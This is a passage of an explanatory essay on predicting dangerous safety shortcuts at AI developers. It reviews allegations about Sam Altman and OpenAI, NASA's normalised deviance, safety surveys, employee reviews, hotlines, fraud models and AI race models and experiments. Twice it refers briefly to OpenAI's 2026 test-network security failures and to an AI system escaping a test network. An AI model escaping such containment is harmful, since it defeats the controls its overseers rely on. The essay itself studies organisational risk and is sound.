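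Large numbers of staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned with a mostly new board. That board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the review's conclusions that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The review produced no written report. Altman has said he believes that all the directors who joined after his return received oral briefings on it, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Outsiders can't judge the review without knowing what the lawyers asked and what they found.

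In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker. They had obtained Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The reporters found no "smoking gun" in either set of documents. They describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions by Altman, such as offering two people the same job. Many of these might seem trivial alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, quotes the article at length in his blog post *OpenAI #16*.

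The machine-learning study of Chicago police by Stoddard and colleagues found that officers with many minor incidents were a greater risk than those with a single serious one, which is some reason to take such an accumulation seriously. But only a few of the allegations concern safeguards. One is that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention this during hours of briefings with the board.

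In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the reporters that it got 1 to 2 per cent. The team's researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. An employee who posts as roon replied to the article that alignment research continues and is among the company's largest and best-equipped programmes.

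The third allegation dates from OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Amodei had insisted on keeping a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with and start helping any rival that came close to building advanced AI safely. He then discovered that the deal gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from merging with such a rival. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

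According to people on a call after his dismissal, Altman answered the board's accusations by saying, "I can't change my personality". He doesn't recall saying this. He told reporters that he still prioritizes safety, though his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", and that he feels the weight of his responsibility every day.

### What the accusations predicted

Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI" (an AI with abilities as general as a person's). Nobody can check this prediction, because he named no act or date. In 2024 Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their claim covers companies in general, and "reliably" allows for any number of exceptions.

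The accusations could have supported more specific forecasts. A director who believed Toner could have predicted that within a year Altman would again fail to tell the board about a skipped safety review. The India release can't confirm that prediction, since it happened before Altman's dismissal and was part of the evidence. The superalignment pledge would have been a better test, because OpenAI had announced a specific share of its computing power and the pledge still had years to run when Sutskever wrote his memos. Anyone who thought Altman's promises were worthless should have predicted that OpenAI would break it.

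But such a bet may not have depended on Altman's character. Computing power was scarce and OpenAI could earn money with it, so a forecaster who knew nothing about Altman might have made the same bet. The New Yorker reports that when Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. If she was right, the pledge may have begun as the kind of optimism that Schrand and Zechman describe rather than as deliberate deception.

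The dispute over exit agreements is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said the company never took back anyone's equity, and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." If that is true, the episode fits Davidson and colleagues' finding about loose controls, and helps forecast what OpenAI's managers might do unsupervised. Otherwise it belongs on Sutskever's list, as evidence of what Altman himself might do.

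Character would also have been a poor guide to the fate of a proposal, known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan", to make governments compete to fund the company. Some employees were appalled. According to Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, executives grew more enthusiastic about the plan and dropped it only after several employees talked of resigning. Hedley thought the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the idea. Even if Hedley's account is right, a forecaster who knew Altman's attitude but not the employees' would have got the outcome wrong.

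None of the accusations described here could have shown how well OpenAI would seal off its test networks before the security failures of 2026, because an executive who is evasive with his board can still employ excellent security engineers. Who made the decisions about those networks is a separate question.

The memos also lack a comparison group. Sutskever and Amodei were recording one man's failings, and no one has published seventy similar pages about the heads of other frontier developers. The more often colleagues could write such memos about careful leaders, the less the memos should change a forecast. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a given leader will take some dangerous shortcut. If colleagues could write such memos about 80 per cent of the leaders who take shortcuts and 40 per cent of those who don't, the memos raise that chance to 33 per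 cent. If they could write them about 80 per cent of both groups, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

### Accusers who became rivals

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both main accusers later founded AI companies. Leike moved to Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who objected to how it set up its for-profit arm, is Amodei's brother-in-law. These people may gain customers, recruits or reputation if the public decides that Altman is untrustworthy.

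Their later rivalry can't explain what they wrote, because Amodei took his notes while he worked at OpenAI and Sutskever compiled his memos as its chief scientist. They could still have had other motives, such as wanting more influence over the company, and whoever gave the notes to reporters may have chosen the most damaging pages. The two men reached similar conclusions without being close friends, which lends those conclusions some support, but they worked at the same company and may have heard the same stories.

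Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the accusers' honesty. OpenAI published the computing pledge, and Altman confirmed that the equity clause existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave up his equity rather than sign the exit agreement, which suggests that he at least believed his criticisms. The earlier silence of other former employees is weak evidence in Altman's favour, because under the agreement speaking up could have cost them a great deal of money. The employees who demanded his return also had money at stake, since their equity was worth more if the company survived.

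A forecaster therefore has to check rivals' claims one at a time. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, and he and Altman give conflicting accounts of why they fell out. Mowshowitz thinks Altman lies often but finds his account more accurate than Musk's.

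## Which signs inside an organisation come before violations and accidents?

The evidence about Altman comes from one company, and nobody has collected similar evidence about its rivals. Researchers in older industries can compare hundreds of workplaces, because factories record injuries and regulators publish fines. They have found several signs that tend to come before violations and accidents, including poor answers in safety surveys, certain words in employee reviews and, less obviously, few internal complaints. Each improves forecasts a little. The most famous sign is that an organisation gets used to warnings, but hardly anyone has tested whether this predicts violations or accidents.

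### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the case. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the accepted explanation that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to a schedule, had knowingly overridden the engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters.

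She had started with the most controversial cases in which NASA seemed to have broken its own rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that these turned out to be "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, a NASA waiver was a formal procedure with its own paperwork, though the official investigators took waivers for reckless exemptions from safety requirements.

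Vaughan found that people at NASA gradually came to treat departures from a safety standard as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. It was a cycle of five steps: a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the shuttle came back safely, engineers used the flight as evidence in the next review.

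The cycle began in 1977, when tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of tightening. Engineers judged that the rings would still seal it. In 1981 hot gas damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for no damage. The engineers looked for the cause, changed the putty that shielded the rings from heat, and worked out how much damage a ring could survive. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the repairs seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning. In 1985 gas got past the first ring on a cold day, and the second ring held. Later that year NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, then waived it for one flight after another.

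At each review, the engineers compared new O-ring damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. Every step was small, so nobody at NASA noticed how far the standard had moved between 1977 and 1986. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, who by then were used to reports of damaged rings.

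If Vaughan is right, the Challenger managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. But the engineers had told them about the danger, so the decision still counts as a dangerous shortcut, because the definition covers anyone who "knows, or has been told". An organisation can therefore take a dangerous shortcut even if nobody in it has the character that the memos about Altman describe.

### Why the pattern is not yet a predictor

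Vaughan knew which part had failed before she started reading NASA's files, which also recorded many other accepted problems that never destroyed a shuttle. She writes in her chapter *System Effects* that every mission had anomalies on many parts, so neither damaged O-rings nor falling foam looked like a signal of danger. NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle flights, so someone who predicted a disaster whenever it launched with an accepted anomaly would have been wrong about 133 times.

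The same problem arises when comparing organisations. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run dangerous technology and ten of them have a disaster within a decade. Investigators find that all ten had got used to warnings, which is known as normalised deviance. If half of the other 990 had too, then 505 organisations show the sign and only 2 per cent of them had a disaster, which is just double the base rate. If only 50 of the others had, the figure is 17 per cent, and the sign is a much better predictor. The ten disaster reports would read the same in both cases, so a forecaster could not work out from such reports, however many there were, which case is real.

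Some evidence suggests that the pattern persists. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. NASA had grown used to foam strikes in much the same way. A reader of Vaughan's book could have predicted in 1996 that the agency would again come to accept a recurring fault, but not which fault would be fatal or when.

To use normalised deviance as an indicator, researchers would need a definition they can check before a disaster. They could count how often an organisation exceeds one of its own safety limits and then loosens that limit, both in organisations that had a disaster and in those that didn't. AI developers' safety frameworks would suit this kind of study because anyone who keeps the old versions can see what changed and when.

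### Safety surveys

Psychologists have done this kind of counting for another sign, safety climate, which means employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers ask workers, for example, how committed their managers are to safety, and average the answers over a team or site.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from industries such as mining, health care and manufacturing. Across 13 samples with 421 groups of workers, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, where 0 means no connection and −1 means that better climate scores match fewer injuries perfectly. For individual workers the correlation was only −0.14, so one person's opinion of the climate is a weak predictor of whether that person will get hurt.

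No personality trait in the analysis had a correlation as strong as the group figure. Conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.26, and a taste for risk had one of 0.20, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The organisation might therefore matter more than the character of the people in it, but the comparison favours the group figure, because luck largely decides whether a particular worker gets injured in a given year, and much of that luck averages out over a group.

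A bigger problem is that only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. Most of the rest measured climate and injuries at the same time, or asked about injuries that had already happened. A worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm may rate the company's safety lower as a result.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that surveyed safety climate before the injuries from studies that surveyed it afterwards. The correlation between climate and injuries was −0.24 when the survey came first and −0.29 when the injuries came first, a difference Beus and colleagues call very small. Accidents change the survey answers at least as much as the answers predict accidents, so a survey taken after an accident partly measures that accident's effect.

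A correlation of −0.24 is weak. If survey scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, which injury rates don't quite do, the workplace with the worse score would go on to have more injuries in about 58 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The results also varied so much between studies that in some workplaces the relationship may be absent or reversed. And the surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, perhaps because managers and equipment changed in the meantime.

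Questions about management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries better than the surveys as a whole. Their correlation with injuries was −0.30, and they were the only part of the surveys that predicted injuries fairly consistently across workplaces. So an assessor with time for only a few questions should probably ask employees how committed their managers are to safety.

Injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite an official American audit suggesting that workers don't report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. If workers at badly run sites are the most afraid, those sites will look safer than they are, and the surveys will seem to predict injuries less well than they do.

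It's also unclear whether a survey that predicts common injuries can predict a catastrophe. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Slips and falls are common enough to study, but their causes may have little to do with those of an explosion or an AI system's escape from a test network.

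### What employees write in reviews

Employees also leave public evidence on Glassdoor, a website where they anonymously review their employers, listing pros and cons and giving advice to management. In *Tone at the bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) used the text of these reviews to predict which American companies would be penalised for breaking the law. The offences included accounting fraud, unpaid overtime and breaches of nuclear safety rules.

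The researchers found the warning words by comparing reviews of companies that later committed violations with reviews of similar companies that didn't. They weighted each word by how much more often it came before a violation and added the weights into an index, which they then tested on data they hadn't used to build it. Some of the most heavily weighted words are unsurprising, such as "unethical", "harass" and "hazard". Others, like "Saturday", "holiday" and "push", seem to reflect long hours and aggressive management.

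The method picked up warning signs at Wells Fargo, an American bank. Its staff opened about two million accounts that customers had not asked for, because managers had set sales targets that many employees could not meet honestly. In the paper's online appendices, Campbell and Shang quote a 2012 review complaining that everyone lied about their numbers. That was a year before a newspaper exposed the practice and four years before regulators fined the bank. The bank's index rose steadily from 2008 to 2013, then fell sharply as the bank lowered its targets and dismissed managers. But some of the reviewers who mentioned hard sales goals still gave the bank's culture four or five stars out of five.

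One scandal, like the Challenger disaster, proves little on its own. Campbell and Shang also compared two groups of companies that had no violations between 2008 and 2011. Companies in the first group went on to commit violations in at least two of the next six years, while those in the second committed none. The index rose in the first group before the violations and fell in the second. Studies of disasters leave out this kind of comparison, so the evidence for the index is much stronger than the evidence for normalised deviance.

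Past violations were still the best single predictor for companies, as they were for financial advisers and police officers. But most companies commit no violation in a given year, and fewer than half had any during the study, so a forecaster has no record to use for most of them. Campbell and Shang found that the reviews helped most with these companies and with risks several years ahead.

The full model, which combined the reviews with company size, industry, press coverage and past violations, scored 31.5 per cent with one year of earlier data and 35 per cent with two. On this scale, 0 means no better than giving every company the same probability, and 100 means perfect prediction. The scores don't measure how many of the companies a regulator flagged would turn out to be offenders. The method would also be harder to use on a frontier developer, which has far fewer employees than a national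 bank. Companies that knew someone was counting words could also encourage staff to post positive reviews.

Star ratings may be more useful for detecting misconduct at headquarters. Makridis and Zhou's *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct* found that employees' ratings fell by 0.2 standard deviations during financial misconduct, before the public knew. The drop was concentrated among older employees, probable managers and people who worked in the same state as the head office. Adding ratings also improved a standard model for predicting accounting fraud. Campbell and Shang found that ratings added little once they had the text of the reviews, but they were predicting many kinds of violation, and a branch employee who sees unpaid overtime may know nothing about false accounts. A forecaster should therefore consider who is complaining as well as how many people are.

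### When silence is the worse sign

Many companies run a hotline or website where employees can report misconduct to management, often anonymously. A company with more reports does not necessarily have more misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more active systems had fewer lawsuits.

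*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post by the two researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher than another's, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, had 3.9 per cent fewer lawsuits pending the following year. Over three years, it had 6.9 per cent fewer and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Employees at the more active companies did not make more complaints to regulators.

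Stubben and Welch argue that every company has problems, and that a high number of reports means managers hear about them early enough to act. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their reporting systems less, and so did companies whose accounts relied more on managers' discretion, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, the hotline company that supplied their data, the researchers describe executives who aim to receive no reports at all. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

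The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since well-run companies may have both busy hotlines and fewer legal problems. That uncertainty matters more to a manager deciding whether to promote the hotline than to a forecaster. For a forecaster, the bigger problem is that a difference of 3.9 per cent is far too small to identify a particular company as dangerous. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits from the finding.

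In Chicago, by contrast, officers with more complaints were more likely to commit misconduct. All the Chicago complaints went through one system, so differences between officers partly reflected what they did. Companies differ greatly in whether employees know about the hotline, trust it and fear retaliation, so the number of reports partly reflects employees' willingness to speak. A sudden rise in reports at one company, or several reports about the same manager, might still be a bad sign. A lack of hotline reports, or of public warnings from a developer's staff, is reassuring only if there is other evidence that employees would speak up.

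### Fraud-detection models

Accounting researchers have gone further than anyone else in combining signs into a formula. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Patricia Dechow and colleagues, 2011) looked for differences between the published figures of companies that the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts and those of other companies.

The simplest version of their model uses seven features. Several concern profits that a company has recorded before receiving the cash. For example, a company that invents sales will report more money owed by customers, because no customer ever pays for them. The model also uses rising stocks of unsold goods, changes in profitability, and whether the company has recently raised money from investors, which gives it a reason to look healthy.

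The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, *p*. Dividing *p* by the base rate, *b*, gives the F-score:

F = *p* / *b*.

An F-score of 1 means average risk, and a score of 2 means twice that. Only about 0.37 per cent of the yearly accounts in this study were known to be misstated, so even a company with an F-score of 2 had less than a 1 per cent chance of being one of the known offenders.

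Yang Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, trained a model to detect fraud from 28 raw figures in each company's accounts. The model combined many decision trees, each trained on a sample with most of the honest companies removed, because a model trained almost entirely on honest companies can score well by never predicting fraud. On accounts from 2003 to 2008, they reported an AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.672 for a model using Dechow's features.

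Stephen Walker challenged this result in *Econ Journal Watch* in 2021. A fraud often lasts several years, so it can appear in both a model's training data and its test data. The model can then score well by recognising a company from the training data. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this, but Walker argued that they had labelled these long frauds inconsistently and that their method's advantage depended on the labelling. They disputed his conclusions and later published a correction.

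Even the disputed figure of 0.725 is only about as good as the results for the violence tools and the Chicago police model. Researchers have decades of audited annual accounts from listed companies, but the extra data have not produced a clearly better ranking.

Messod Beneish and Patrick Vorst (2022) compared seven such models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* and found that whether a model was worth using depended on who used it. Even the best models produced more than 100 false positives for every fraud they caught. For auditors, each false positive can mean extra work or a lost client, and all seven models cost more than they saved. Investors, who can avoid a flagged company's shares, gained from two of the models. Several were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations anyway and do little damage to an innocent company by investigating it.

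### The frauds nobody found

All these models are based on offenders who were caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) estimates how many escaped detection, using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators, journalists and investors scrutinised those companies too.

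If Andersen's clients had been about as honest as other companies, any extra frauds exposed among them would normally have stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues use the difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They also estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 per cent. The true share may be higher, because the new auditors presumably missed some frauds too.

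Undetected fraud makes a model's flags look less accurate than they are, because some of the apparent false positives are really frauds. Suppose a model flags 100 apparently honest companies for every known fraud. If it flags hidden frauds as readily as known ones, and two-thirds of frauds are hidden, then about two of those 100 companies are guilty. The flags would be right about 3 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, but nearly all of the flagged companies would still be innocent.

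Missing outcomes can also make a worthless sign look useful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies commit fraud, and that half of the fraudulent companies and half of the honest ones have grown unusually fast. Fast growth is then unrelated to fraud. But if investigators are suspicious of fast growth, they might catch 25 of the 50 fast-growing frauds and only 8 of the other 50. The records would then show fraud at 5 per cent of fast-growing companies and 1.6 per cent of the rest. A researcher would conclude that fast growth triples the risk, and the investigators would think their suspicions had been right.

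Any of the indicators here could mislead in this way. Past violations may predict future ones partly because regulators keep watching known offenders. Angry employees may both write bad reviews and tip off the authorities. A company with a busy hotline may settle disputes before anyone sues, so it could have fewer lawsuits without having less misconduct. A disaster such as a shuttle explosion can't go unnoticed, but disasters are so rare that forecasters have few to learn from. Shortcuts are more common, but outsiders may never hear of most of them.

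The ratings in the table are for predicting the outcomes researchers studied. All of the ratings should be lower for predicting dangerous shortcuts by AI developers.

| Indicator | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past violations | More violations later | Strong. The best single predictor in Campbell and Shang's model, though closer scrutiny of known offenders may explain part of it |
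| Poor safety climate across a group | More injuries later | Moderate. Many industries, but a weak correlation (−0.24) that fades with time |
| Employees doubt management's commitment to safety | More injuries later | Moderate. The most consistent part of the surveys (−0.30) |
| Warning words in employee reviews | More violations later | Moderate. Tested on new data, and most useful for companies with no record |
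| Falling employee ratings | Financial misconduct under way | Limited. A small drop, mostly among employees likely to know |
| Few internal complaints | More lawsuits later | Limited. A very large data set but a small effect, and silence can have innocent causes |
| Unusual patterns in the accounts | More detected fraud | Moderate for ranking companies (AUC about 0.7), poor for accusing one |
| Repeated acceptance of warning signs | Probably more disasters | Weak as a predictor. Detailed case studies, but no count of organisations that had the habit and no disaster |

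## Does competitive pressure predict shortcuts better than character does?

Past conduct has been a much better guide than competitive pressure to who will take shortcuts. Some people think external pressure matters more than an organisation's violation record or safety climate, because almost any executive would cut corners if a rival were about to overtake. There is some evidence that pressure makes shortcuts more likely, but we can't use it to predict which of two companies will take them if both face the same amount.

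### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, in which teams take risks only because they have rivals. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

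The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and *μ* and *e* are both 1.

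If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both face the same choice. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with *n* teams costs *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

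up to a maximum of 1. Here both teams choose 0.5. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. A chooses 0.45 and B chooses 0.3. A still wins, with a 55 per cent chance of disaster.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, B can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. Suppose A chose 0.5. B would then choose a level just under 0.2, because it prefers a nearly 20 per cent chance of success to a victory for A, which is worth nothing to B. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level until B no longer gains by undercutting it. That happens at 0.3, the gap in capability divided by *e*, where the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the gap were 0.8, the chance of disaster would be only 20 per cent.

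The formulas in the paper also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

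The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other and when skill matters more than risk-taking in developing the technology. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to give up safety.

If the model is right, a forecaster should watch how close the leading developers are to each other and how much each would mind losing. Every team in the model has the same preferences, and the difference between a 20 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster comes entirely from the gap in capability. But the model is an argument rather than evidence, and it assumes that only one team can win, that precautions always slow a team down, and that every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is.

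The model's enmity term, *e*, also reflects character, because how much a leader would hate to see a rival succeed depends partly on personality. Two leaders with different values of *e* could take different risks in the same race, but for simplicity Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same value.

### A race between human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They paired 338 participants online, with each pair playing two companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

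The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2. Unsafe also paid a few pence more per round, whatever the other player did. But the winner, unlike the loser, risked a "setback" and the loss of everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

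At the higher risk levels, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn much less than two who always chose Safe. Two Safe players could expect about 59 units each, where 100 units were worth £2. Two Unsafe players could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but both groups chose it about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to affect their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

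This second result is the experiment's main evidence against character as a predictor, but it is weak because one choice between gambles is a poor measure of character. The choice also measures willingness to risk one's own money, whereas a developer's shortcut endangers other people.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. But the groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

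### What predicted Unsafe choices

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices participants made from the second round on. This exploratory analysis is less reliable than a registered test, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1. Raising about 2.718 to the power of a factor's coefficient gives its odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds. The figures below come from their fullest model.

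| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move was Unsafe, player's own was Safe | 0.607 | 1.83 | Clear (*p* = 0.002) |
| Player is one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 | Borderline (*p* = 0.048) |
| Player's own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | 1.24 | Weak (*p* between 0.05 and 0.1) |
| Player's own last move was Unsafe, opponent's was Safe | −0.193 | 0.82 | No clear effect |

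The opponent's last move mattered most. With an odds ratio of 1.83, a player who had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have a 65 per cent chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. The player's own first move may reflect a lasting tendency that the gambles missed, because players made it before they had seen anything of their opponent.

The effect of race position is more complicated than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on what both players had just chosen. The model captures this with interaction terms, which are added to −0.296 to give the effect of being a step ahead in a particular situation. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the added term is 0.466. The total is 0.170, an odds ratio of 1.19, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play for these players. The odds ratio is 1.23 if both players had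 just chosen Unsafe and 0.92 if only the opponent had.

Falling behind was associated with noticeably more Unsafe play in only one of the four situations, when both players had just chosen Safe. In a simpler version of the model, without interaction terms, race position had no clear effect. The experiment therefore does not show that the company in second place is the one most likely to take dangerous shortcuts.

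The effect of the opponent's last move is also less certain than the table implies. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, its odds ratio was only 1.33, which could be chance (*p* = 0.057). That model gives each pair of players its own baseline. If two players drive each other into constant Unsafe play early on, their baseline includes part of that influence, which lowers the estimated effect of the last move. The models may divide the same influence in different ways, but the size of the effect remains unclear. The researchers say that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

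The fullest model's pseudo-*R*², a measure of fit on which values between 0.2 and 0.4 are excellent, was only 0.04. Without the players' previous moves and positions, it was 0.009. The state of the race therefore predicted choices better than age, sex, nationality, risk attitude and first move combined. But most of the variation between choices remained unexplained, even though the game had only two options and the computer had recorded every earlier move.

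The researchers also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the players copied reliably and the maximum risk was 90 per cent, Unsafe play almost disappeared, because the best strategy was to start Safe and then repeat the opponent's last move. The human players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The simulation matched their choices best when copying was much more haphazard.

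Every participant had a rival and played for the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less safe. That would require a second group who developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize. A setback also cost a player at most a few pounds and harmed nobody else, while a dangerous shortcut at a real company by definition removes a protection for other people. And a chief executive answers to engineers, lawyers and regulators, any of whom might make a shortcut harder.

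### Debt, cash and injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied real companies under financial pressure by counting injuries at work. They combined American injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies. They compared the same workplace in different years, so permanent differences between workplaces, such as a foundry and an office, could not affect the result.

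When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22 per cent of its assets, the injury rate was 5.6 per cent higher the following year. That would take an average workplace from about 4.1 to about 4.4 injuries per 100 workers. Injuries were not similarly linked to the company's debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

Bad managers might both borrow too much and neglect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three outside events that changed how much cash companies had. In 2004, Congress temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. Injury rates then fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at companies whose debts were about to come due. When oil prices rose, injuries fell at oil companies'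 non-oil businesses, which could share the money.

A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow had effects of 8.7, 11.9 and 8.4 per cent in the three tests. Each test has weaknesses. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the credit crisis, and the oil test covered only 19 companies. However, unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced the same pattern three times.

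An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it counted inspection violations rather than injuries. A company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule, for example by training workers less. This is a reason not to rely only on official violations when predicting dangerous shortcuts.

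The US Chemical Safety Board blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery partly on a decision to leave a worn valve in place because of pressure to cut costs. This case resembles a dangerous shortcut much more closely than the average injury does, but it is only one case, and investigators chose to study it because people died.

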